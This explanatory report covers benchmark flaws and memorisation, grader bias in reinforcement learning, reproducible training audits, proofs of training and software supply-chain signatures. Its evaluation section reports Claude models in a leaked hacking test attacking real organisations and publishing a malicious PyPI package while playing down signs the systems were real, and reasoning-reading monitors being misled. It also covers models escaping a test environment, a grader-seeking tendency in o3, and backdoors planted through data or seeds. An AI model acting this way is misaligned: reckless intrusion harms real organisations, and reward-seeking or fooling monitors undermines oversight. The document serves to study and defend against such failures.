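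There is also a possible conflict of interest, because Claude audited some benchmarks that Anthropic had used to present the same Claude model. When Wang and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, average scores rose by nearly 10 percent on two coding benchmarks. They report no sign that Claude favoured itself, but scores would also rise if an auditor mistook hard tasks for broken ones. A developer should not let its own model decide alone which questions count. Both tools point to the exact file behind each finding, so a person can check it without trusting the model's judgement.

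### A popular coding test and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified shows that faults can survive careful human review. It has 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of each problem and has to repair the program, and the harness then runs the project's own tests on the result. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older one. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers took part in the cleaning, and three of them reviewed each problem.

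In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems.

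In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs. One test imported a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a model that fixed the problem with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and covered work the model had not been given. One task described a single bug, but its tests checked the repair of three. Auto Benchmark Audit independently flagged both examples as major faults.

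About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, are flawed even if every problem outside the audit is sound. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, had earlier put the error rate at 5 to 10 percent but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Flawed tests lower scores, but OpenAI also found that models can score higher because they have seen the benchmark's public problems and solutions in training. Every model OpenAI examined could reproduce an original repair or specific details of the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. Memorising such details can give a model a higher score than one that is better at programming.

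How an evaluator runs a model also affects its score. After Epoch AI upgraded its tools, environments and token limits in February 2026, the models it retested scored significantly higher. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its machines, while OpenAI left out 23 for GPT-5. Omissions like these probably matter much less, since Epoch AI estimates that its own would change one model's score by only a tenth of a point.

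OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, and later retracted that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken. The engineers were more than twice as likely as the agents to report tests that let incomplete repairs pass. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so the real number may be higher.

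Models can sometimes pass a broken task. If the engineers were right, about a quarter of the tasks have misleading instructions or overly strict tests, yet models had already reached a pass rate of 80.3 percent. Some models must therefore be passing faulty tasks, perhaps by guessing the missing detail from nearby code or by remembering the original repair. Subtracting the broken share from such a score therefore doesn't produce a fair one.

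### When the test environment is misconfigured

Tests of hacking ability depend heavily on the environment. In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, a model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. These exercises should normally be sealed off from the internet, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that some were not. Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other, and a misconfiguration left the machines online while the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access.

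In three incidents, Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. During a safety test, one model caused a small supply-chain compromise by publishing a malicious package on PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

The misconfiguration went unnoticed for months. Anthropic found the incidents only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs, after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic thinks checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, would have revealed the problem sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts, including a fourth incident from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

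In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, largely because Claude's written reasoning described the real systems as part of a simulation. After further experiments, it revised this diagnosis, concluding that the models had played down strong evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly. The misconfiguration that let the models reach the internet doesn't explain why they continued despite that evidence. Sealing the environment would have prevented these incidents, but similar ones can occur without a leak. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

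A leak like this also spoils the measurement, because when a model spends hours attacking the wrong company, evaluators learn little about whether it could have solved the exercise.

Automatic monitoring would not have been a complete safeguard either. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. A language model that audits another can be misled in this way. An ordinary program could test whether the practice machine can reach the internet by trying to contact an outside address, and the model's reasoning would not affect the result.

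### When the grader trains the model

A faulty grader does more lasting harm when a developer uses it for reinforcement learning. In this training, the model writes answers, a grader gives them scores called rewards, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model therefore learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake. For example, if the tests for a coding task let incomplete repairs pass, training on those tests rewards the model for writing them.

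Random grading errors partly cancel out over many answers, but a consistent bias adds up. Suppose a grader slightly prefers answers containing a certain word, and each round of training raises the odds of that word by 5 percent. After 100 rounds, the odds would be about 130 times higher (1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131). A word that initially appeared in one answer in 10,000 would then appear in about one in 80.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a similar case, in which use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose for the model, produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate in other responses.

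The cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets the engineers audited, it tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problem that didn't. Nobody had intended this. The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy personality, but as mentions of these creatures increased there, they increased by nearly the same proportion without that personality.

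The habit then spread to another model through the training data. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than its predecessor did. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding tool. The evidence comes from patterns that fit together well, not from a controlled experiment with and without the reward.

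Mentions of goblins are harmless and unusually easy to count. A grader that slightly preferred confident answers to accurate ones could spread a worse habit in the same way, and nobody could find it by searching for a word.

The grader can also receive information it should not have. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that a technical error affected three Claude models before anyone noticed. The error exposed about 8 percent of the models' chains of thought, or written reasoning, to the reward function. Rewarding the reasoning may teach a model to make it look good, which would make it less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

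More generally, a model may learn to do whatever it believes a grader will reward, not just pick up one grader's quirks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions were more inclined to choose the behavior the grader would reward. This was one run of one model, so it doesn't show how strong the tendency is in released products.

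A developer can't rely on the training grader to reveal such problems. If the same grader also scores the finished model, it will give high marks to the habit it rewarded in training, so the score will rise as the fault gets worse. This is a common-mode fault. The test needs a grader that played no part in the training and preferably works in a different way. OpenAI's investigation began because users and employees noticed the odd language themselves.

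## Can an outsider rerun the training and confirm the result?

An outsider can do this, but so far only for fairly small models or at a high cost. The aim is to show that the declared data, code and random numbers produce exactly the published weights. If the trainer secretly added poisoned documents, tampered with the loss function or edited the weights afterwards, a faithful rerun would produce different weights, but a rerun of honest training usually produces different weights too.

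### Why an honest rerun doesn't match

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same software version, deterministic settings and random seed (the number that starts a random number generator). The weights still differed between GPU types, and the differences grew as training went on.

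Part of the cause is the order of addition, which varies between GPUs. The chips' circuits differ as well. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, found that one generation of NVIDIA chips adds 16 products in two groups of eight, while the next adds all 16 at once. They also give this example:

65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The answer is 0.002. One NVIDIA GPU returned 0.0020 and another returned 0.

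Besides rounding, differences in random numbers and data order can make it hard to reproduce the result. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences of random numbers from the same seed. The order of the training examples can depend on how many machines share the work, so an auditor with fewer machines may train on different batches.

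### Recording how the trainer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues start with a client who pays a company to train a model, later becomes suspicious, and asks an auditor to repeat the training. The method is called "optimistic" because the auditor repeats the training only if someone complains.

The trainer calculates each layer of the model in 64-bit arithmetic, then rounds the result to 32 bits. Results from different chips normally differ only in the last digits of the 64-bit number, so rounding removes the differences. In the same way, if the trainer's chip gives 7.2999999 and the auditor's gives 7.3000001, rounding to whole numbers gives 7 for both.

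Rounding fails when a number falls almost exactly halfway between two rounded values. If the trainer gets 7.4999999 and the auditor gets 7.5000001, the first rounds to 7 and the second to 8. Such cases are rare, but training involves so many calculations that they do occur, and the two runs then diverge. In the experiments, rounding alone didn't keep the weights the same.

The trainer therefore keeps a log of rounding decisions. In this example the log contains "down", so the auditor also rounds down and gets 7. But copying every decision would sometimes create a mismatch. Suppose the trainer gets 7.9999999 and rounds up to 8, while the auditor gets 8.0000001. The auditor would match the trainer by rounding down to 8, but would get 9 by copying "up". The trainer writes "ignore" in the log for numbers this close to their rounded value.

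With this log, every pairing of trainer and auditor among the three GPU types produced identical weights. The researchers tested this by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare.

The log is large because it has an entry for every number that every layer outputs. After compression, it took at least 91 megabytes per training step for ResNet-50 and 18 for GPT-2. Training ResNet-50 for 100 passes through 50,000 pictures, in batches of 64, therefore produces about 7 terabytes. Almost all of it is unnecessary, since the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 numbers per step, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

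The log also gives a dishonest trainer a little freedom. A trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use can find the numbers that fall near the halfway point and choose which way to round each one. With n such numbers, the trainer can choose among 2ⁿ possible models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a backdoor of the trainer's choice, because all of these models still come from the correct data and settings. Their argument is plausible but not a proof, and they leave a full analysis for later work.

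### Finding the first disputed step

If the auditor's final weights differ from the trainer's, either party could be at fault. The client needs a way to settle the dispute without paying for a third training run.

Both sides take a hash of the weights at regular intervals during training. A Merkle tree then combines all these hashes into one. Each side joins its hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results, until only one hash, called the root, remains. With four sets of weights whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the root is

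H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄)),

where H means "take the hash of". Any change to any of the four sets of weights changes the root, so a trainer who has handed over the root can't quietly rewrite the history of the run.

If the two roots match, the audit is over. If they don't, the two sides compare H(h₁, h₂), which covers the first half of training. If these hashes differ, the runs diverged in the first half; otherwise, they diverged in the second. The two sides then split that half in the same way. The search always finds a point where a match turns into a mismatch, because the runs began with the same weights and finished with different ones.

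Suppose that training took a million steps and both sides hashed the weights after each one. Every comparison halves the number of steps that could contain the first disagreement:

1,000,000 → 500,000 → 250,000 → … → 1

Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 comparisons are enough. The two sides now agree on the weights before one step and disagree on the weights after it. A judge repeats that step and sees who was right. The judge could be a court's expert with a single computer, and can rule against either a trainer who cheated or an auditor who made a false accusation. A trainer who refuses to hand over a hash fails the audit.

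Only one of the auditors a client consults has to be honest, because one honest auditor can expose the disputed step. But the auditor needs full access to the data and the weights, which the developer of a closed model may not want to give.

Hashing after every step is slow. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports about 15 seconds per hash for a language model with 8 billion weights, including the extra numbers that the training program keeps for each weight. Its method compares hashes at only about 20 points spread across the whole run, then repeats the disputed twentieth with 20 new points inside it, narrowing down to a single step. A million steps would need five rounds. The repeated work adds up to 1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 and so on, or a little over 5 percent of the original training.

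The search then continues inside the disputed step, which is a long list of operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The two sides compare hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs to find the first operation whose inputs match but whose outputs differ. The judge then repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

### Cheaper checks that attackers can fool

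Srivastava and colleagues report that their method makes training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. They compare it with the method that *Proof-of-Learning* (Hengrui Jia and colleagues, 2021) introduced, in which the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals. The verifier repeats selected stretches of training, usually those in which the weights changed most, and accepts the result if it is close enough to the saved weights. Saving GPT-2's weights would take 2.78 gigabytes per step, about 140 times as much as the rounding log.

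The weak point is the margin allowed for rounding, because a cheat only has to stay within it. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presents an attack by someone who has stolen a finished model and wants to pass it off as their own work. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the thief trains honestly for a short time, then adds a fake step that jumps to the stolen weights, subtly changing the training examples so that the step passes. The forgery takes less computing than honest training would.

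Proof-of-learning was designed mainly to show that somebody had done the work of training a model. Finding a backdoor is harder, because a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant one and they need not cause the largest changes in the weights. A verifier who reruns only the training steps with the largest changes could easily miss them.

In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which relies on the fact that models often fit examples unusually well just after training on them. The verifier tests each saved set of weights on the data the trainer claims to have used just before saving it. If the model doesn't fit that data unusually well, the claim is probably false. According to Srivastava and colleagues, this method resists several known attacks on proof-of-learning, but it works only for certain kinds of training and assumes that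 this temporary overfitting happens. Donaghy and colleagues think both methods could miss a backdoor planted with only a few examples.

### Making every chip add in the same order

Instead of using a rounding log to correct differences between chips' results, software can prevent those differences. Arun and colleagues built a library called RepOps, which performs each long sum in the same order on every chip. When multiplying two tables, a GPU can still work on thousands of entries of the answer at once, but it adds up the products for each entry from first to last.

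This makes a log unnecessary and removes the trainer's freedom to choose how to round. It also slows training by an amount that depends heavily on the model and the chip. Training a language model with a billion weights took 67 percent longer on an NVIDIA A100, but 374 percent longer on an older T4. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights took 126 percent longer. Each test used one GPU, whereas developers train large models on many.

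RepOps is designed for clients who hire two or more trainers to do the same job. If the results differ, the search for the disputed operation shows who is wrong. The client is guaranteed the correct result as long as at least one trainer is honest, but pays for the training at least twice. If every trainer is dishonest, the client will accept a wrong result.

Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, later used it to train a complete language model, Open-1B, on 48 GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues describe the model, which has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. To make the training reproducible, Gensyn had to control other sources of variation besides the order of addition. Some chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes all of them do that. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so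 every machine gets the same one. The order of the training data no longer depends on how many machines are running.

Anyone can repeat a step of this run on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or a recent Apple computer and compare the resulting hash with the published one. At the reported speeds, a typical step would take about 15 minutes on one H100, the type of chip used for the original training. The whole run would take about two years and five months on that chip, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps.

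Volunteers would have to check almost every step to provide much assurance, because a trainer can do a lot of damage in one. If just one of the 80,957 steps were fraudulent, volunteers who checked 1,000 at random would have only a 1.2 percent chance of finding it. Gensyn published the weights only at every hundredth step, so a volunteer checking a step in between must first repeat the steps since the last published weights. Donaghy and colleagues don't report how many steps outsiders have checked.

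Training took about five times as long as it would have in PyTorch, or nearly seven times as long with the hashing after every step included. Largely for this reason, Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as much data as a similar open model, OLMo 2 1B, and Open-1B scores worse on most tests. The same slowdown would be very hard to accept in a large project. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced the training of a model with 535 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens, which it calls the largest open training run in history.

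Making training reproducible adds much less overhead when the auditor has the same type of chip as the trainer. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports an overhead of only 1.6 to 8.2 percent for making the training of a model with 7 billion weights deterministic on eight identical GPUs. One common way of splitting a model across GPUs is still a problem, because its communication step loses 64 to 89 percent of its speed when made deterministic.

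Badash and colleagues leave all the extra work to the auditor. The trainer can use normal, fast software and has to reveal only which GPU it used. The researchers worked out how NVIDIA's chips multiply tables of numbers and wrote a program that imitates this on an ordinary processor. To find the order in which a chip adds numbers, for example, they gave it large numbers that should cancel out along with tiny ones, and checked which tiny ones disappeared. Their program matched three generations of chips exactly in 100,000 random multiplications. They have not yet applied it to a whole model, and other operations, such as the one that lets a language model attend to earlier words, need more work.

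### Proofs that keep the data secret

All of these methods require somebody to see the data and the weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It is a file the trainer produces to convince others that a calculation was correct, without revealing the private numbers used in it. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the calculation or trust an auditor, but does have to trust the mathematics behind the proof and the software that checks it.

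Arun and colleagues estimate that producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. Srivastava and colleagues compared their rounding-log method with a system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, which proves the training of an image classifier with 10 million weights. The proof took 22 minutes for each step, though later accounts give about 15, while training and auditing with the rounding log took 6 seconds. The proof has the advantage of staying at 1.36 megabytes however long the training lasts, whereas the rounding log grows by about 1.2 megabytes with each step and is larger after two steps.

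Other systems are faster. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that *zkDL* (2023) needed less than a second per step for a different network with 10 million weights. The same review concludes that proofs of training have become feasible for useful but limited models.

Fine-tuning with LoRA is easier to prove because it trains only a small addition to the weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports such proofs for language models with up to 13 billion weights. For the slowest model, generating the proof took 249 seconds, and preparing the cryptographic commitments (codes that tie the trainer to particular numbers without revealing them) took another 554. Checking the proof took less than 4 seconds. These figures are for one training step on one example. At that rate, a thousand steps would take more than nine days, and developers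 normally use many examples in each step.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system as a proof of training, but the system proves how well a finished model does on a test. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the trainer can't prepare the model for it. Proving the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights took 131 seconds. The proof would be useful against faulty or dishonest test scores, but it provides no evidence about the training data. A backdoored model would pass unless the auditor's text happened to contain the trigger.

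Nearly all of these systems also prove a rounded version of the model's arithmetic, not the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs perform, because cryptographic proofs work with whole numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this unacceptable for training, where the purpose is to show what the GPUs actually did. Rounding is also a problem for tests, because Liang and colleagues prove the score of a quantized copy of the model, and quantization can change how a model behaves.

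| Method | What a successful check shows | Whom the client must trust | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | The weights came from the declared training, apart from a few rounding choices | One honest auditor | 117 million weights, fine-tuned | Training takes 1.2–1.4 times as long, plus a large log |
| Arun and colleagues | The hired trainers' result is correct | One honest trainer among those hired | 1 billion trained, 8 billion fine-tuned | 67% and 126% longer on A100 chips, and at least two runs |
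| Donaghy and colleagues | Each repeated step is correct | Enough volunteers to cover every step | 1.61 billion, trained from scratch | 5 to 7 times slower |
| Liao and colleagues | A fine-tuning step is correct | Nobody | 13 billion, one step on one example | Up to 13 minutes per step |
| Liang and colleagues | The test score is correct | Nobody | 13 billion, main operations only | About 2 minutes per test text |

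Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system for models with hundreds of billions of weights. The trainer would publish hashes of its calculations during training, and devices on the network cables would independently record what the machines sent one another. The auditor would then pick steps at random, and the trainer would have to prove them correct. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training and that a working version is about three years away. Nobody has built the system yet, and they list 13 open problems. The design doesn't cover reinforcement learning or "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Both are now common in leading models.

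### A perfect match can repeat the same mistake

The most serious objection to this work is that a rerun repeats whatever was wrong the first time, whether poisoned data or a bug in a library that both sides use. The hashes will then match and make the faulty model appear sound.

During an earlier attempt to train Open-1B, for example, Donaghy and colleagues noticed that one measure of the updates was slowly growing. They eventually traced this to their own attention code, which was returning zeros instead of the gradients needed to adjust certain weights. They fixed it before the final run. An auditor who replayed the faulty run with RepOps would have got the same zeros, and every hash would have matched.

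Donaghy and colleagues accept that an audit can't remove a model's biases. They value it because it lets the auditor know for certain what went into the model. Diverse double-compiling gives the same kind of assurance for a compiler. The audit rules out secret data and secret changes to the code, so anyone looking for a backdoor can concentrate on what the developer published. Poisoned documents in that material are still hard to find, though.

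In principle, an auditor can better answer the objection about shared libraries by rerunning the training with different software. If that software can do its sums in any order, the results will match only approximately. Donaghy and colleagues trained a second copy of their model in PyTorch on the same data in the same order, and by the end its loss differed from the original's by about 0.2, compared with a final loss of about 2.6. They attribute this gap to the 8-bit arithmetic they used to speed up RepOps. That is probably right, but a gap this large could also hide a moderate bug.

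In a stricter test, the published method would specify the order of additions in every sum. A second team could then write its own library from that description, without looking at the first, and training with either library should produce identical weights. A match would be strong evidence against a bug or backdoor in either library, although both teams might misread the description in the same way. An independent version of RepOps would be particularly valuable because RepOps is proprietary and comes from the company that trained the model.

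Badash and colleagues' simulator is the closest thing to this so far. It could check multiplications from NVIDIA's chips without NVIDIA's closed libraries. However, they designed it to copy the chips' behaviour, so it may share any consistent flaw in a chip's design.

### Choosing the random numbers together

A rerun uses the trainer's random numbers, which a dishonest trainer may have picked to plant a backdoor. Even without doing that, a trainer could try many seeds and publish the run with the most convenient result. An auditor who repeated that run would find nothing wrong. Trying many seeds would be far too expensive for a large model's main training run, but cheap for a short fine-tuning run.

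Open-1B used the seed 42, a number that programmers often choose as a joke. It is an unsuspicious choice, but Gensyn still made it alone. The trainer and one or more outsiders could instead choose the seed together:

1. The trainer publishes hashes of the data and the code, so that neither can change later.
2. Each party secretly picks a random number and publishes a hash of it.
3. After all the hashes are public, everyone reveals their number.
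4. They add the numbers together and keep only the last digits.

If the trainer picks 417 and an outsider picks 862, the sum is 1,279 and the three-digit seed is 279. Real numbers would be much longer, so that nobody could guess them from their hashes. Each party had to commit to a number before seeing the other's, so neither can control the seed, and it is random as long as one of them is honest. The first step matters too, because a trainer who knew the seed in advance could arrange the data to suit it.

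This would be easy to add to a system like Gensyn's, where all the randomness already comes from one seed. It would be harder to agree on what happens when a run fails. Someone who dislikes the seed can refuse to reveal their number, and a trainer who dislikes the model can blame a technical fault and start again. Developers often have good reasons to restart, as Gensyn did when it found its bug. The parties would therefore have to draw a new seed for each attempt and publicly record abandoned attempts.

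## What do signatures and build records prove?

Signatures and build records prove where a file came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe. They require far fewer resources than rerunning a training job, and developers can attach them to a package, a model or a dataset. The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 is hard to catch with these checks because the project's own release system built and signed it.

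### Five kinds of record

| Record | What a successful check shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to one that somebody hashed earlier | The earlier file was already bad |
| Signature | Someone with the right key or account approved the file | A thief has the key, or its owner approved a bad file |
| Build attestation | A particular build system made the file from a particular version of the source | The source or the build system is compromised |
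| Bill of materials | The producer declares that these parts are inside | The producer left something out |
| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip reports that the machine started with this software | The software itself has a backdoor |

A hash that sits beside the file on the same website gives little protection, because whoever replaces the file can replace the hash too.

To sign a file, the publisher combines its hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. The publisher must protect the secret key, and users must find out who owns the public one. Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need for a long-lived key. A release job on GitHub proves its identity to Sigstore, receives a certificate that expires within minutes, signs the file with a temporary key, and deletes the key. The certificate contains the name of the repository, the job,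 and the branch or version label it ran from.

Users still have to decide which names to accept. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, simulated a rule that raises an alarm whenever the name on a package's certificate changes. The alarm went off for 75.8 percent of packages with at least two such signatures, largely because the name includes the branch or version label. Ignoring the label cut the figure to 13.9 percent.

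A model usually consists of many files. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, which the Open Source Security Foundation published in 2025, covers them all with one signature. The signing program makes a list of every file and its hash,

(name₁, H(file₁)), (name₂, H(file₂)), …, (nameₙ, H(fileₙ)),

and the publisher signs the list. If somebody then swaps one weights file or edits a chat template, the check fails. NVIDIA began signing the models in its NGC catalogue this way in 2025. The signature doesn't help when a third party quantizes the model, because an honest copy and a malicious one are both new files that the original developer never signed.

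A build attestation is a signed record of how a build system made a file. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), npm, the main repository for JavaScript packages, introduced attestations in 2023, and PyPI, its Python counterpart, followed in 2024. The paper notes that these attestations identify who built a package but not which repository distributed it. In the 2022 torchtriton attack, Python's installer fetched a package with the right name from the wrong repository. A check that accepted any valid attestation would not have prevented this, because attackers can produce accurate attestations for their own packages.

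SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework, grades how far users can rely on a build record:

- **Build level 1:** a record exists, but the developer could easily have falsified it.
- **Build level 2:** a hosted build service produces and signs the record.
- **Build level 3:** the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the project's own build steps.

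SLSA's build levels measure how hard it is to forge the build record. They don't rate the source code, which now has its own set of SLSA levels. The highest source level requires two trusted people to agree to each change.

A bill of materials lists a product's components. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for models and datasets, so a developer can declare a model's training data and the model it started from. A program that generates the list from the project's declared dependencies will miss anything an attacker added during the build. For a toolchain audit, the list must also include the tools used to build the product, because a malicious package on the training machine can alter the weights without becoming part of the model.

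Hardware attestation concerns a machine, not a file. As the machine starts, each program hashes the next one before running it, and a security chip combines the hashes:

m₁ = H(m₀, H(program₁)), m₂ = H(m₁, H(program₂)), and so on.

Replacing any program changes the final value, which the chip signs with a key from its manufacturer. An auditor could use the signed value to check which training program a distant machine started. The auditor would need to know the correct hash beforehand, which is much easier if the program has a reproducible build. The auditor must also trust the manufacturer and be fairly sure that the machine's owner hasn't tampered with the hardware. In 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server extracts secret keys and can then forge the server's reports.

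### How many packages carry these records, and who checks them

Attestations are still rare. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found them on only 2.0 to 6.6 percent of packages in the repositories PyPI, npm, Crates.io and RubyGems. Santos-Grueiro reports much higher figures for npm, 51.4 percent of popular packages and 25.9 percent of randomly chosen ones, but counted only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years. That excludes the many packages that are more or less abandoned, so the two results are compatible. Neither study covers signed models or datasets, and Hugging Face doesn't require developers to sign uploads.

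Less is known about how many users check signatures and build records. Since November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages, has offered an optional rule that blocks a release if an earlier one had stronger evidence of its origin. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned the rule on, and 37.1 percent of them had made exceptions. These figures are very partial because they cover only one tool and only public projects.

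The rule can block legitimate releases. It blocked the latest version of 1.6 percent of the 1,000 most popular npm packages and 7.6 percent of a sample of recently updated ones. A single release caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. It was a genuine security fix for an older version of semver, a widely used component, but a maintainer had published it by hand without an attestation, so pnpm could not distinguish it from a takeover.

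Santos-Grueiro also applied the rule to 12 past attacks that used stolen logins or tokens. It flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of those past the rule by adding evidence of their own. The rule would have missed the March attack on LiteLLM, because LiteLLM had not yet published any attestations and the malicious versions looked no worse than the earlier ones.

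### From the record back to the source

An attestation would be more useful if an outsider could take it, rebuild the package and compare the results. Solarin and colleagues tried this automatically on 34,005 packages. Their program looked for the right version of the source code, rebuilt the package with standard commands and compared the files. It ignored differences that don't affect how the package runs, such as timestamps and documentation. For packages without attestations, multiplying the share of rebuilds that finished by the share of those that matched gives the overall success rate:

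| Repository | Rebuild finished | Finished rebuilds that matched | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

These rates would be somewhat lower if the researchers had included packages with no link to public source code. An installer that required a successful rebuild would therefore reject at least two-thirds of ordinary PyPI packages, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

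Packages with attestations did much better. On npm, about 53 percent matched overall. But when Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages without using the attestations, the rate fell by only 1.5 percentage points, and the attestations added no more than 3.6 points in any repository. Most of the advantage comes from the kind of project that adopts attestations, which tends to have tidy builds anyway.

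The records leave out much of what a rebuilder needs. The most common cause of a mismatch was a different version of a build tool. For example, the original build of one Python package used Cython 3.2.3, but the rebuild used 3.2.6 because the project had not specified a version. In other cases, the release job had changed the source code just before building. An attestation may then point to the wrong code, because it records the version that started the job, which may differ from the one that went into the package.

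### Testing the records against the October attack

Most of these records would not have stopped the malicious LiteLLM release. Its hash on PyPI matched the malicious file, and its signature was genuine. The attacker had redirected LiteLLM's release system to a malicious repository, so an attestation could have correctly identified LiteLLM's real release job. It would have exposed the attack only if it had also recorded where that job fetched the code and someone had checked that source.

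Other attackers have also published malware through projects' own authorised release jobs. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious npm versions, from 46 packages, that were released this way, and two of the malicious Ultralytics versions in 2024 came through that project's own workflow. But the 119 npm versions are under 3 percent of the 4,229 malicious versions in the survey. Most attackers still seem to upload directly, and a required attestation is a real obstacle to them.

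Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* overstates the protection that automated releases provide. It concludes that attackers cannot use a compromised developer account to publish a malicious version of Mozilla.ai's rival to LiteLLM, because the package is published only through an automated release job and no maintainer holds a PyPI token. The October attacker did more or less that, by using stolen developer tokens to operate the release system.

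Comparing the LiteLLM package with its public source would have revealed the tampering. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) reports such a comparison by the security company SafeDep. The source archive on PyPI matched a version of LiteLLM's public code except for five edited files. Four of the edits also appeared in legitimate releases. The fifth added a line to the build settings that put three malicious files into the installed package. No public version of the source contained that line.

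That line would have been hard to notice. Legitimate LiteLLM releases also differ slightly from their source, so an automatic alarm would have gone off for them too, and people learn to ignore such alarms. The version label on GitHub was also misleading, since it pointed to code whose own version number was 1.108.0. A full rebuild would have been harder still because LiteLLM contains compiled code. Solarin and colleagues found that Python packages made with the same build tool match their source far less often than those written purely in Python.

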